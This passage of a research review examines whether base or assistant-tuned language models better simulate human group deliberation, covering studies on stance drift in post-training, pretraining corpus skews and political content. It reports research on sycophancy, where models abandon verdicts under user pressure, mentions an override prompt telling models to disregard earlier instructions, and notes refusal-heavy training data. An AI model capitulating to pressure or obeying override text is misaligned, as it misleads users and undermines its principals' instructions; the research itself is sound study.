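These studies compare tuned models with people or with one another, so they can't isolate the effect of tuning. For example, GPT-4.1 kept opposing camps apart and Claude Opus 5 did not, but their developers used different pretraining data as well as different post-training.

The agents' tendency to repeat their earlier positions may occur in any language model. A speaker who has just argued for a reactor will probably argue for it again, so a model trained only to predict text should continue in the same way. In Kang and colleagues' mixture, the first speech rules out many possible speakers. The effect may still be stronger in an assistant, which could treat "You support the resume side" as an instruction as well as a fact about the speaker.

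The same caution applies to simulated deliberations in which one model writes every participant, because the participants all share that model's assumptions about which arguments are convincing. This would also be true of a base model.

Tuning is a more likely cause of the uniform opinions at the start. In the Korean study, two GPT-6-sol personas with the same sex, age, education and region gave the same first and second choices 46% to 47% of the time on three questions, compared with 4% to 8% for real people. Matched pairs in the survey experiments showed the same kind of repetition with tuned models and much less with base models. Tuning might also cause the excess agreement, since raters like conciliatory answers, but the evidence for that is indirect. Base models' advantage in multi-round games suggests they would follow a discussion better, though in those games they were continuing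 real people's choices.

Wali and Tayyab did not run any base models, which they list as a limitation. They cite a study by Neeley Pate and colleagues as evidence that base models also fail to reproduce human motivated reasoning, the habit of judging evidence by whether it suits one's side.

### The missing matched-pair test

No published experiment seems to have put matched pairs of base and assistant-tuned models through a group discussion and compared both models with a human record. The closest is *DEBATE* (Chuang, Tu and colleagues, 2025), which provides the kind of human record such a test would need. It recruited 2,832 people living in the United States to discuss 107 controversial topics in groups of four, and kept the 697 groups (2,788 people) whose records were complete and usable. Each person wrote short posts, chatted with the other three members in turn, and privately rated their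 opinion before and after.

The researchers then built an agent for each participant from that person's demographics, opening opinion and reasons. Without further training, the simulated groups converged much more than the human ones. Supervised fine-tuning on some of the human conversations reduced this excess convergence, even on topics that weren't in the training data, although the agents still did not change their opinions quite as people did. This resembles a small version of Leike's plan to train a model on recorded deliberations. But two of the three models they fine-tuned, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Mistral 7B Instruct, were already assistant-tuned, so the experiment can't show whether assistant training caused the excess convergence.

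A matched-pair test could run each group's discussion with both the base and the instruct version of Llama 3.1 8B. Both versions should write the discussion as a plain transcript, and the instruct version should also write it in its usual chat format, so that any difference between the versions could not be due entirely to the prompt format. Each version would also need a sealed-monologue run and a run in which agents only answer the opinion question again. The researchers would then compare how many agents changed their minds, in which direction, and how much disagreement remained in each group.

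If the instruct version converged more than people did and the base version did not, post-training would be the likely cause. If both versions moved toward the same position, the corpus or the simulation method would be a more likely cause. Comparing the two versions after fine-tuning both on the human conversations would also be of practical use, because a simulator built on Leike's plan would be fine-tuned this way anyway. The fine-tuning might remove most of the difference between them.

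The base model would be harder to test. Kang and colleagues found that base models sometimes wander off topic, and a discussion among six simulated participants could become incoherent before anyone was persuaded. Discarding the incoherent discussions would make the base model look better and might also remove the most heated ones. The researchers would have to decide in advance on a rule for discarding transcripts, apply it to both models, and report how many they discarded from each.

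## Training experiments on when values enter a model

The experiments described so far compared finished models. If post-training is the source of most trained dispositions, those dispositions should be weak in a base model and appear only during post-training. Researchers can test this by saving copies of a model, called checkpoints, throughout training and asking each one the same questions. The prediction holds fairly well for opinions on particular topics but poorly for the tendency to give way under pressure.

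### How quickly fine-tuning sets a stance

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, followed four base models through post-training, two from Llama-3 (3 and 8 billion parameters) and two from Qwen-3 (4 and 8 billion). They used 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics, adapted from prompts that people in 75 countries had written for chatbots. One question was "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" Each checkpoint answered every question five times. GPT-4o, an OpenAI assistant, estimated how likely each answer was to support the topic, oppose it or be neutral.

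The *stance distribution* of a model on a topic T is the average of these probabilities,

v(s, T) = E[p(s | x, y, T)],

where x is a question on the topic, y is the model's answer and s is one of the three stances. *Drift magnitude* is the change in one stance between two checkpoints, v at the later one minus v at the earlier one. If the neutral share on a topic rises from 0.20 to 0.50, the neutral drift is 0.30.

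SFT shifted stances early, in a direction that depended on the training data. When Bhatia and colleagues trained the smaller Llama base model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, its neutral share on immigration rose by 0.38, mostly within the first 9% of training. Training the same base model on Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions and answers, raised the neutral share by 0.01 and the supportive share by 0.15. Although people use both datasets to teach models to follow instructions and not to give them views on immigration, the shifts matched the stances in the data. Of the examples related to the 11 topics, 72.3% were neutral in WildChat and 67% were supportive in Alpaca.

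GPT-4o had instructions to label any answer that avoided a stance "neutral", so the category includes refusals as well as balanced discussions. Bhatia and colleagues examined 500 neutral WildChat conversations and found that 62% were refusals and 38% were balanced discussions. Much of what the model learned from WildChat was therefore probably reluctance to answer. That reluctance is still a trained disposition, and it is poorly suited to simulating a farmer with strong views on immigration.

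### What preference optimization adds

Bhatia and colleagues then trained the fine-tuned models on two standard preference datasets, using three methods. PPO (proximal policy optimization) uses a reward model and a penalty for drifting from the starting model. DPO (direct preference optimization) raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one directly, without a reward model. SimPO is a simpler variant of DPO that drops the comparison with the starting model and mostly stops widening the gap between the two answers' probabilities once it is large enough.

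They conclude that this stage changes stances little, though this is more accurate for some topics than others. On abortion, no stance moved by more than 0.13 with one of the datasets. On climate action, support rose by 0.20 with PPO and 0.27 with SimPO. The preferred and rejected answers in these datasets mostly take similar stances and differ in tone, length or style, so they provide little information about which stance to take.

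To test that explanation, Bhatia and colleagues made a dataset in which the answers did differ in stance. For 9,453 prompts, another model wrote one answer supporting a position and one opposing it. They labelled the supportive answers as preferred in one run and the opposing answers as preferred in another. The table gives the change in the preferred stance for the smaller Llama after SFT on WildChat.

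| Topic and preferred stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration, support | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.15 |
| Immigration, oppose | 0.08 | 0.46 | 0.02 |
| Abortion, support | −0.01 | 0.84 | 0.43 |
| Abortion, oppose | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| Climate action, support | 0.05 | 0.44 | 0.24 |
| Climate action, oppose | 0.04 | 0.57 | 0.02 |

Preference optimization can therefore overturn the stances that SFT set if the preference data favours one side. This fits Korbak and colleagues' formula, in which a reward that does not depend on stance leaves the split of opinion unchanged.

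The differences between methods are harder to interpret. Bhatia and colleagues attribute them to the training objectives, such as PPO's penalty for drift, and found that a smaller penalty allowed more movement. But they also trained DPO at 20 times the learning rate they used for PPO and SimPO, which alone could explain part of DPO's larger effect. PPO also had a larger effect on another of their models, where it raised opposition to climate action by 0.42.

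These are small models with simple training pipelines. But Bhatia and colleagues cite later work by Josh Engels and colleagues, who traced the safety behaviour of Google's Gemini mainly to SFT, so SFT may also be important in larger assistants.

### Opinion shares in the data and in the answers

Real training data mix opinions from more than one side. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) varied this mixture in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* They started with the Pew questions that Santurkar and colleagues had assembled and kept those on which two groups gave different majority answers, which left 200 questions for political party, 156 for education and 104 for religion. They wrote 25 paraphrases of each training question and built 11 training sets per attribute, with the first group's share of the answers rising from 0% to 100% in ten-point steps.

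Three base models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and OLMo 2 7B, were trained along five paths. All five began with SFT. One stopped there, and the others continued with DPO, with GRPO, or with both in either order. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) is a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers and makes those that earn higher rewards more likely.

Their measure of the result is the agreement score,

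Agr = n₁ / (n₁ + n₂),

where n₁ and n₂ count the questions on which the model's answer matches the majority of the first and second group. If a model matches Democrats on 60 questions, Republicans on 30 and neither on 10, its score is 60/90, or 0.67.

On questions whose paraphrases had been in the training data, the models' answers were more lopsided than the data. When one group had a 70% share of the training set, for example, the model agreed with that group more than 70% of the time. This pattern appeared when Liu and colleagues scored only each model's most probable answer, and it remained when they used the full probabilities. Theஸecond check was needed because scoring only the top answer counts a model that is 60% sure as wholly on one side, which could create the pattern artificially.

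Training also shifted the models' answers to questions on topics absent from the training data towards the larger group, but less strongly. The lean grew as the share moved between 30% and 70%, then levelled off.

SFT exaggerated the mixture, which is surprising because its training loss, like that of pretraining, favours matching the frequencies in the data. Training paths that ended in GRPO exaggerated the mixture less than SFT alone or paths that ended in DPO. Having the models reason before answering brought their scores close to the shares in the data.

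The result matters for Leike's proposal to train a simulator on recorded deliberations. If 70% of the recorded participants favoured a reactor, the simulated participants might favour it more strongly. But Leike's model would receive each speaker's background text, which should help it distinguish the two sides. Liu and colleagues' training examples had no such text.

An existing political lean was easiest to remove with more SFT. Liu and colleagues began with 11 versions of Llama whose agreement with Democrats ranged from 0.00 to 0.99. A second round of SFT brought every version to an even split when 40% to 60% of the new data was Democratic. With DPO, a strongly partisan version needed a clear majority of opposing answers to reach an even split. On training paths that included GRPO, some versions never reached one.

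A model's lean was also hard to change with a prompt. In one test, a prompt told models to disregard earlier instructions and choose the other party's majority answer. Among models trained in two stages, this changed only 14% of the answers that had agreed with Democrats if the model leaned Democratic after both stages, and 39% if it was neutral after the first and leaned Democratic after the second. A persona prompt also instructs a model to give answers it would not give by default, so an early lean might persist under one too. But these models had learned little except how to answer survey questions, and an ordinary assistant would probably follow such an instruction more often.

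A model can also pick up another model's dispositions from data that contain no opinions. Liu and colleagues had partisan models answer 5,000 questions from each of three sets covering mathematics, general knowledge and common sense, then trained smaller base models on the answers. In every case, the smaller models took on some of their teacher's partisan lean. Developers often train new assistants on answers written by earlier ones, as both WildChat and Alpaca allow, so an assistant may have opinions that nobody chose to put into its training data.

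### What a base model's neutral answer can mean

These results suggest that post-training shifts models toward one side, but the evidence that base models start out balanced is weak. Although the models with which Liu and colleagues began the final stage of training mostly had agreement scores near 0.5, they were not raw base models and had already been trained on an evenly mixed set of opinions.

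The base models chose the first option on at least 94.9% of the questions, whatever the question was, which is a more extreme case of the preference for the letter A seen in the survey experiments. If the Democratic answer came first as often as the Republican one, such a model would have an agreement score of about 0.5 and look even-handed. Liu and colleagues therefore left the base models out of their analysis of values.

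Free-text answers have a similar problem. Suppose three models each answer a question about immigration 100 times:

- The first writes 50 answers for more immigration and 50 against, all of them clear.
- The second writes 100 answers that weigh both sides and decline to choose.
- The third wanders off into unrelated text 100 times.

Simulating a public requires a model like the first. On Bhatia and colleagues' measure, the first model has a neutral share of 0 and the other two each have a neutral share of 1, so the measure doesn't distinguish between those two.

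This complicates any comparison between a base model and its tuned version. A base model might give 30 supportive answers, 30 opposing ones and 40 off-topic ones that are counted as neutral. If it always answers after fine-tuning and splits 50/50, its neutral share falls by 0.40 and its supportive share rises by 0.20, although the balance of opinion among real answers is unchanged. Bhatia and colleagues added the word "Response:" after each question to help the base models answer, which would reduce the number of off-topic answers but probably not eliminate them. Some of the rapid early drift could therefore come from a model learning to answer questions at all.

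That cannot be the whole explanation, because fine-tuning on either WildChat or Alpaca teaches a model to answer, yet the same base model ended up with different stances depending on which dataset was used. Comparing two fine-tuned versions of one base model therefore gives better evidence about the effects of training data than comparing either version with the base.

Researchers could separate the possibilities by asking base models questions where one answer is far more common, so that random answers would stand out, and by reversing the wording to see whether the stance reverses too. They could also report the shares of off-topic answers, refusals and balanced answers separately. Without such checks, an even split from a base model is poor evidence that it has no leaning.

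### Giving way under pressure

Huang and Cai (2026) addressed some of these problems in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, a test of social pressure. They questioned 741 checkpoints from 30 lineages (the series of versions from early pretraining to a released model) and flagged those that failed a test of questions with known answers.

Each trial opens with a short moral account, such as one from someone who put peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. Huang and Cai wrote the assistant's first verdict themselves, making it "wrong" in one version of the trial and "acceptable" in another. The user then states an opinion, challenges the answer without giving a reason ("Are you sure?"), or makes a neutral remark, and the model gives a second verdict.

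Their measure of *capitulation* is how often the model abandons the first verdict after an opposing opinion, minus how often it does so after the neutral remark. The subtraction is important for base models. At the end of its first pretraining stage, OLMo 3 7B abandoned 46% of the verdicts after a neutral remark, little better than chance. An opposing opinion raised this to 70%, so capitulation was 0.24.

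Some base models already capitulated often. In OLMo 3 7B, capitulation rose from 0.24 to 0.59 within 2,000 steps when the developers added instruction-style text late in pretraining, and it was still 0.54 in the finished base model. K2-Horizon 3.7B already capitulated at its first available checkpoint. Apertus 8B better fits the usual view that assistant tuning introduces capitulation, with a rate of only 0.10 in the base model and 0.27 after supervised fine-tuning.

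Among the 29 lineages with both a base and a final version, post-training raised capitulation in some and lowered it in others, with a median absolute change of 0.11. Even for two assistants made from OLMo 3 7B, post-training lowered capitulation in the Instruct version but raised it in the Think version, which reasons before it answers.

This counts against the idea that using a base model would make simulated panellists resistant to social pressure. Most of these models yielded to pressure before any rater had judged their answers, so they may have learned to do so from the way people write to one another. The OLMo result also shows that a "base model" may already have been trained on text that resembles an assistant's conversations. Grief-Albert and colleagues used the same base model, Olmo 3 7B, in one of the matched pairs in their survey experiment.

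This has limited implications for deliberation. The model was continuing a conversation between a user and an assistant, not speaking as a farmer among neighbours. Huang and Cai compared models with one another, not with people, so 0.54 could be more capitulation than people would show or about the same. A model may also defend a planted verdict less firmly than one it reached itself. *Locating sycophancy across training stages in open language models*, an anonymous study that Huang and Cai cite, found that base models seldom gave up their own correct answers when challenged without an argument, whereas tuned models did.

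Post-training had a much clearer effect on *which* verdicts a model gave up. For each of 240 accounts, Huang and Cai recorded how much pressure changed the model's answer. They then tested how well this pattern at an earlier checkpoint predicted the pattern in the released model, after allowing for verdicts that the earlier checkpoint abandoned without pressure. The score is

I = 1 − (error with the earlier pattern) / (error without it),

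so 0 means that the earlier pattern adds nothing and 1 means that it predicts perfectly. The median score for base models was 0.03. In the OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 families it rose to between 0.39 and 0.89 after SFT. After DPO, scores reached 0.78 to 0.97 across a slightly wider set of models.

Assistants made from the same base model abandoned their verdicts for different reasons. In the peanut case, the opposing opinion raised the chance that Hermes 3 would abandon its verdict from 12% to 94%. For Meta's assistant, built on the same Llama 3.1 8B base, the chance rose only from 49% to 60%. The main exceptions were five models trained by reinforcement learning directly from a base model, without supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The base model predicted their patterns with scores from 0.33 to 0.94.

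The outcome of a simulated deliberation depends on this pattern as well as on the average. If one assistant's panellists yield on nuclear waste and hold firm on electricity prices, while another's do the reverse, the two panels may reach different decisions even though their members change their minds equally often. At most one of them can match the pattern of a given human panel. Using a base model would remove the part of the pattern that comes from post-training, but nobody has shown that the base model's own pattern is closer to people's. In most lineages that pattern was unstable, and even neighbouring pretraining checkpoints shared little of it.

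### Values planted before post-training

Bhatia and colleagues studied only post-training, so their results cannot show how much pretraining contributes to a model's values. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) varied pretraining and kept post-training the same. They wrote a constitution, a list of values for an assistant, and had another model add short first-person comments based on it to about 10% of the pretraining documents. One model was trained on these comments throughout pretraining, another only near the end, and a third not at all. All three then received the same SFT, whose example answers expressed the constitution's values.

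The researchers tested the finished models on moral dilemmas that the training had not covered, such as whether an AI should report fabricated results in a trial of a life-saving drug. Among the 3-billion-parameter models, the one trained on the comments from the start chose the risky option 19 percentage points less often than the one that saw them only late in training, and 18 points less often than the one that never saw them. It ranked truthfulness and justice highest, while the other two favoured learning and creativity. Changing the share of safety examples in SFT from 0% to 60% made little difference to these results.

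Bhatia and colleagues changed models' stances on abortion and immigration with post-training alone, so Minder and colleagues' conclusion that post-training "cannot install values that were not learned in pretraining" is too strong as a general claim. The two results are compatible if SFT mainly affects answers on topics its data cover, while values learned earlier have more influence in unfamiliar situations. Liu and colleagues found a weaker effect on questions the models were not trained on, which is consistent with this explanation.

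The planted values also needed suitable post-training to affect the assistant's choices in the dilemmas. Most of the benefit in the dilemmas disappeared when Minder and colleagues used ordinary answers in SFT instead of answers in the planted character's style. A base model can therefore contain a disposition that ordinary questions don't reveal. Minder and colleagues marked every comment with a special token, so a simulated farmer in a transcript without that token might never show the planted values, though they did not test this.

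Their comments were artificial, but ordinary pretraining text has effects too. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that text about AI systems changes how a base model behaves when it plays an AI. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that base models already distinguish five kinds of moral concern internally, and that post-training rearranges these distinctions rather than creating them. The distinctions aren't evidence of a moral leaning, because a model has to represent loyalty to write a loyal character, whether or not it tends to favour loyalty.

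Post-training can also weaken values it doesn't target. In *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026), models that had learned compassion for animals late in pretraining lost some of it when trained to be helpful but kept it when trained on programming. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, trained four base models on one value at a time and measured the effect on 66 values. The similarity between two values' written descriptions barely predicted whether training on one would affect the other, with a rank correlation of 0.05. Comparing the models' internal activations predicted these side effects better, with a correlation of up to 0.45, but still left most of them unexplained. Someone choosing an assistant to simulate a mini-public therefore can't infer how post-training has changed the panellists from the developer's published list of values.

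## Studies of the pretraining corpus and its skews

Minder and colleagues chose the values they planted in their pretraining text. An ordinary corpus contains whatever people happened to publish and developers decided to keep, so nobody chooses its values. The main argument against base models as simulators is that such a corpus represents some kinds of people much better than others.

### Who writes the text

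*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) examines C4, a corpus of 365 million English web pages from an April 2019 crawl. Servers in the United States hosted 51.3% of the sampled pages. For every 10,000 of these, the sample had about 340 pages hosted in India, 10 in the Philippines, 6 in Pakistan and 3 in Nigeria, although each of these countries has tens of millions of English speakers. Server location is only a rough guide to a writer's location, since a shop in Lagos may rent space on an American server.

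*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) instead uses what website owners wrote about themselves, taken from the "about" pages of 10.3 million English-language websites crawled between 2020 and 2023. It assigns a country to 63% of the sites, with the United States still first, the United Kingdom second and India third. Organizations ran about three quarters of the sites. Among individuals, the most common occupations were in arts, design, entertainment, sports and media. The method misses people who write only in forums and comment threads, whose writing may most resemble a public discussion.

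Other popular sources also have narrow groups of authors. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) reviews the sources that developers usually treat as good text. For GPT-2, OpenAI collected web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. In 2016, 71% of Reddit's users were men, 59% were aged 18 to 29, and 43% called themselves liberal while 19% called themselves conservative. In an open copy of that corpus, 1% of the web domains supplied 75% of the documents, and the largest were British and American news outlets. Wikipedia's editors are disproportionately men and seldom come from rural areas. Retired farmers from Ohio are therefore rare as authors in all of these sources.

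*Which Humans?*, by Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023), suggests that finished models reflect this imbalance. They put World Values Survey questions to OpenAI's GPT, drew 1,000 answers to each, and compared these with the answers of 94,278 people in 65 nations. They measured each nation's similarity to GPT by correlating its average answers with GPT's. Similarity fell as cultural distance from the United States rose, with a correlation of −0.70 between the two across the 49 nations that had a distance score. GPT's answers were closest to those of the United States and Uruguay. Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan were among the nations whose answers were farthest from GPT's.

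They also asked GPT to list ten ways an average person might complete the sentence "I am…". The answers mostly named personal traits rather than family ties and social roles, as Westerners' answers tend to. If a prompt says little about a simulated nurse from Busan, a model with this default may fill in the rest with Western assumptions.

Atari and colleagues consider the training data the most likely cause, but they did not compare a base model with its tuned version, so post-training may have contributed. A nation's similarity to GPT was also more strongly correlated with its wealth (0.85) than with the share of its people who use the internet (0.69). This slightly weakens an explanation based on who writes online, although the share of people online is a poor guide to how much English they write. GPT also differed from every nation on two of the main dimensions along which nations vary,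 so describing it as American would be too simple.

### What the filters remove

Much of a raw crawl consists of boilerplate, code, pornography and duplicated text, so developers filter it. C4's filters kept about a third of 1.1 billion English pages. One filter dropped every page containing any word from a list of "bad" words. When Dodge and colleagues sorted a sample of the dropped pages by topic, only 31% fell into largely sexual groups. Other groups were about medicine, science, law and politics.

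The rule also removed documents in some dialects at far higher rates than others. According to an automatic dialect classifier, it removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% in White-aligned English. In the finished corpus, 97.8% of documents were in White-aligned English and 0.07% in African American English.

The rule explains little of that last figure, though. Judging from the removal rates, African American English made up only about 0.11% of the documents even before the rule applied. Either the dialect was already very rare in the crawled pages, or the classifier, trained on tweets, often failed to recognize it there.

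Developers also filter for "quality". For GPT-3, OpenAI trained a classifier to distinguish books, Wikipedia and web pages upvoted on Reddit from random web pages. It then sampled pages according to their scores, so low-scoring pages became rarer but some remained. Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt this classifier and ran it on 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high-school newspapers. Articles from larger schools and from wealthier, better educated and more urban areas tended to score higher.

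Across 10,000 opinion pieces, with other features held constant, the filter scored a piece about Donald Trump and the presidential election 35 percentage points higher than one about food. Doubling a piece's length added 9 points, and using the first or second person took off 5. That last effect is small, but people in a deliberation say "I" and "you" constantly, so a filter like this one makes the most relevant kind of text somewhat rarer.

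Lucy and colleagues tested ten filters on their websites and found a similar pattern by occupation. When they used a copy of GPT-3's filter to remove the lowest-scoring tenth of all pages, they lost 33% of home inspectors' pages and 23% of estate agents' pages. The highest-scoring tenth included 38% of news correspondents' pages. People in less prestigious occupations scored lower on all five quality classifiers, though the effect was small.

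Some results do not fit the idea that filters favour the powerful. Nearly all the filters removed more of the organizations' pages than of the individuals', often because the organizations' pages were short and listed products. Lucy and colleagues had expected the opposite, since organizations can pay editors. The result is compatible with the penalty for saying "I", because a first-person essay can score below other essays and still well above a shop's catalogue. There was also no significant link between a country's scores and its economic output.

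Filters that check whether a page is in English had a clearer geographical effect. One such filter was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as a page from Northern Europe. Some of the Asian pages mixed languages, and others contained local names that the filter mistook for another language. An English corpus filtered this way could lose pages by a nurse in Busan who writes in a mix of Korean and English.

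### Text by a group and text about it

A corpus can contain a lot of text about a group and very little by it. Dodge and colleagues measured the two separately, using dialect as a rough sign of who wrote a page and searching for group names to find pages that mention them.

Dodge and colleagues' best example of how C4 describes groups compares the words "Jewish" and "Arab". Of the emotionally loaded words in the same paragraphs, 73.2% were positive for "Jewish" and 65.7% for "Arab". The gap was smaller in articles from the *New York Times* and absent in those from Al Jazeera, so it varied by source. When the researchers made a question-answering model built on C4 choose between ethnic groups, it tended to link Jewish people with good qualities and Arabs with bad ones. They point out that this doesn't prove that the corpus caused the model's bias.

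The blocklist that removed dialects also removed text about certain groups, and pages that mentioned sexual orientation were the most likely to be removed. In a small sample of removed pages checked by hand, 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual, and several discussed same-sex relationships, including marriage. Along with pornography, a blocklist can therefore remove arguments about a policy, including those made by the people the policy affects most.

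When the corpus contains little text by or about a group, such as farmers, a model may simulate its members vaguely. If the corpus contains plenty of text about farmers by outsiders, the model can produce a vivid farmer who talks as novelists and reporters expect farmers to talk. This second error is harder to notice, and a first-person prompt doesn't rule it out, because novelists also write farmers' speech in the first person.

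Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Bias Go?*, traced associations between gender and occupation from the corpus into a base model and then into two assistants. For each of 220 occupations, they sampled 100,000 documents from Dolma, the pretraining corpus of the first OLMo 7B model, and counted male and female words in the sentences that named the occupation. Female words outnumbered male words for only 28 occupations. Compared with American employment figures, the corpus under-represented women in most occupations.

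They then had the base model and its two tuned versions write more than three million texts about people in these occupations. The base model followed the corpus closely, but women were even slightly rarer in its texts. The version with only supervised fine-tuning (SFT) came closer to the real workforce, while the version also trained with preference optimization over-represented women in most occupations.

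Thaler and colleagues measured how lopsided the texts were by their total variation distance (TVD) from an even split between men and women:

| | Dolma corpus | Base model | SFT | SFT and preference optimization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All occupations | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Construction | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| Healthcare support | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.37 |

A low number can come from an inaccurate portrayal, since real occupations are often far from evenly split between men and women. The base model's score for healthcare support was nearly perfect because it wrote roughly equal numbers of men and women, but most American workers in that field are women.

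The base model received unfinished sentences and the assistants received questions, so part of the difference between them may come from the prompts. Thaler and colleagues also discarded texts that mentioned both sexes or neither. Still, the experiment is good evidence that post-training can reduce how much the corpus's skews leak into a model's output, and that it can also overcorrect. Choosing the base model here would have meant accepting the corpus's skew in which sex does which job.

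### Political opinions in the corpus

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, directly measured the balance of political views in training data. They sampled between 145,000 and 474,000 English documents from each of six datasets, leaving out collections of code and mathematics, and had two language models label each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

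| Dataset | Use | Left | Right | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| Dolma 3 | OLMo 3, main pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | OLMo 3, late pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| SFT data | OLMo 3, post-training | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
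| DPO data | OLMo 3, post-training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

All six datasets contain more left-leaning than right-leaning text, so even a base model is trained on a skewed corpus. But the skew is much stronger in the data used to turn OLMo 3 into an assistant. Among documents with a clear leaning, about 64% lean left in the main pretraining corpus and 86% in the supervised fine-tuning data.

The true ratios may be higher, because the labelling models missed more left-leaning news articles than right-leaning ones. The newer and more heavily filtered OLMo corpora are less skewed than the Pile and RefinedWeb, so more filtering doesn't always come with more political skew. But these corpora differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of filtering.

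Left-leaning and right-leaning documents also differ in the topics they emphasize. Both cover the federal government, climate and China, but left-leaning documents focus more on minority rights, renewable energy and affordable housing, and right-leaning ones on taxation, Christianity, gun laws and markets. Telling a base model that a speaker is conservative may therefore be enough to simulate that speaker in a debate on taxes but not in one on housing, where the model may have few typical conservative arguments to draw on.

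To see whether the models shared the leanings of their data, Ceron and colleagues asked them to agree or disagree with 239 policy statements from European voting guides. Each model answered 72 versions of every statement 30 times. The researchers combined the answers into a stance on each of eight issues, such as migration and social welfare, and compared it with the documents' stance,

(S − O) / (S + O),

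where S is the number of documents that support a policy and O the number that oppose it. The average correlation between models and their datasets was 0.88. It was 0.92 for the OLMo 3 base model and Dolma 3, and 0.96 for the SFT version and its SFT data.

These correlations are less informative than they look because each rests on only eight issues, and the four pretraining corpora are so similar (with an average correlation of 0.96) that OLMo 3 would probably match the Pile almost as well as its own corpus. The OLMo 3 base model is a better sign that pretraining matters. It already leaned the same way as the assistants made from it, so post-training cannot have caused that initial leaning, though the base model leaned more weakly and had no statistically significant stance on two of the eight issues.

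The finding also fits a result from the survey experiments, in which Grief-Albert and colleagues' three base models, including Olmo 3 7B, simulated Democrats a little more accurately than Republicans. A corpus with more left-leaning text could produce that difference, but neither study changed the corpus to test this. Ceron and colleagues cite training experiments, including one by Shangbin Feng and colleagues (2023), showing that training models towards particular political opinions can shift their leaning slightly.

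### Assistants in the pretraining text

Pretraining corpora have always included some machine-written text, although the theoretical case for base models assumes that people wrote it. The largest single source in C4 was Google's patent site. More than a tenth of the site's patents came from offices that require a language other than English, so Google had probably translated most of those by machine. Dodge and colleagues expected the share of machine-written text on the web to grow. Unlike translated patents, chatbot essays sound like a helpful assistant. When people post these essays online, later crawls collect them, and base models learn to imitate chatbots as well as human writers.

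Developers also add such text on purpose. Near the end of pretraining, many switch to a smaller mix of selected material, a stage often called mid-training. This mix may include textbooks written by a model, or questions paired with model answers. OLMo 3's developers, for example, trained it on a mix of about 6 trillion tokens, then on a second mix of about 100 billion.

Huang and Cai found that OLMo 3 7B's tendency to give way under pressure more than doubled during this late stage of pretraining. Yet the text used in this stage has the mildest political skew of the six datasets that Ceron and colleagues measured. Late pretraining text can apparently change how a base model responds to other speakers without pushing its political opinions further to one side. A researcher who checked only the model's opinions would miss the change that affects a deliberation most.

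Some effects of text used late in pretraining appear in the model's behaviour only after further training. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) took six copies of a partly trained OLMo 2 model with 1 billion parameters and trained each on another 500 million tokens of a different kind of text: ordinary web text, filtered web text, writing about norms and values, safety text, mathematics, or synthetic educational text. The safety text described harmful requests, unsafe draft answers and criticism of those drafts. After the same supervised fine-tuning, all six copies refused harmful requests at about the same rate.

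The copies' refusal rates diverged when Lu, Tang and Cavallaro trained them further with DPO to prefer helpful answers, falling by 32 percentage points in the copy trained on web text last and by 24 points in the copy trained on safety text last. Most of the protection disappeared when a model was trained on the safety text first and then on filtered web text. The writing about norms and values, which included rules for AI models, had no consistent effect.

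A simulator built on Leike's plan would also be a fine-tuned base model, so two base models that look alike could respond differently to fine-tuning on the same recordings of deliberations. But the experiment measured refusals in very small models, and the effect shrank as the late text became a smaller part of training. On the full set of test prompts, the gap was 9.1 points when the model had first been trained on 49 billion tokens, 3.0 after 504 billion and about 0.5 after 4 trillion, when the late text was roughly 0.01% the size of the earlier text. OLMo 3's late mix is more than a hundred times larger relative to its earlier training text, although only part of the mix resembles an assistant's writing.

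Other work points to a similar influence on values. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro cite *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026), in which adding documents about an assistant's desired behaviour between pretraining and fine-tuning changed how the later training generalized. Together with Minder and colleagues' planted comments, this suggests that being a "base" model is a matter of degree. A base model from 2020 and one from 2026 may have had different amounts of assistant training, even if neither went through a stage called post-training.

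### Models with an early cut-off date

One way to keep assistant-written text out of a corpus is to use only text from before assistants appeared. Pythia nearly meets this condition, because its corpus, the Pile, dates from 2020, two years before ChatGPT. A model trained on such text cannot have learned the habits of modern chatbots from it.

A corpus with an early cut-off still has the other skews. The Pile has the highest ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents of the four pretraining corpora in the table, and C4 already had its imbalances of country and dialect in 2019. Chatbots cannot have caused any of these. An early cut-off also means an older and usually weaker model. Pythia gave so many invalid answers to Ceron and colleagues' policy statements that its correlation with the Pile, 0.66, was not statistically significant.

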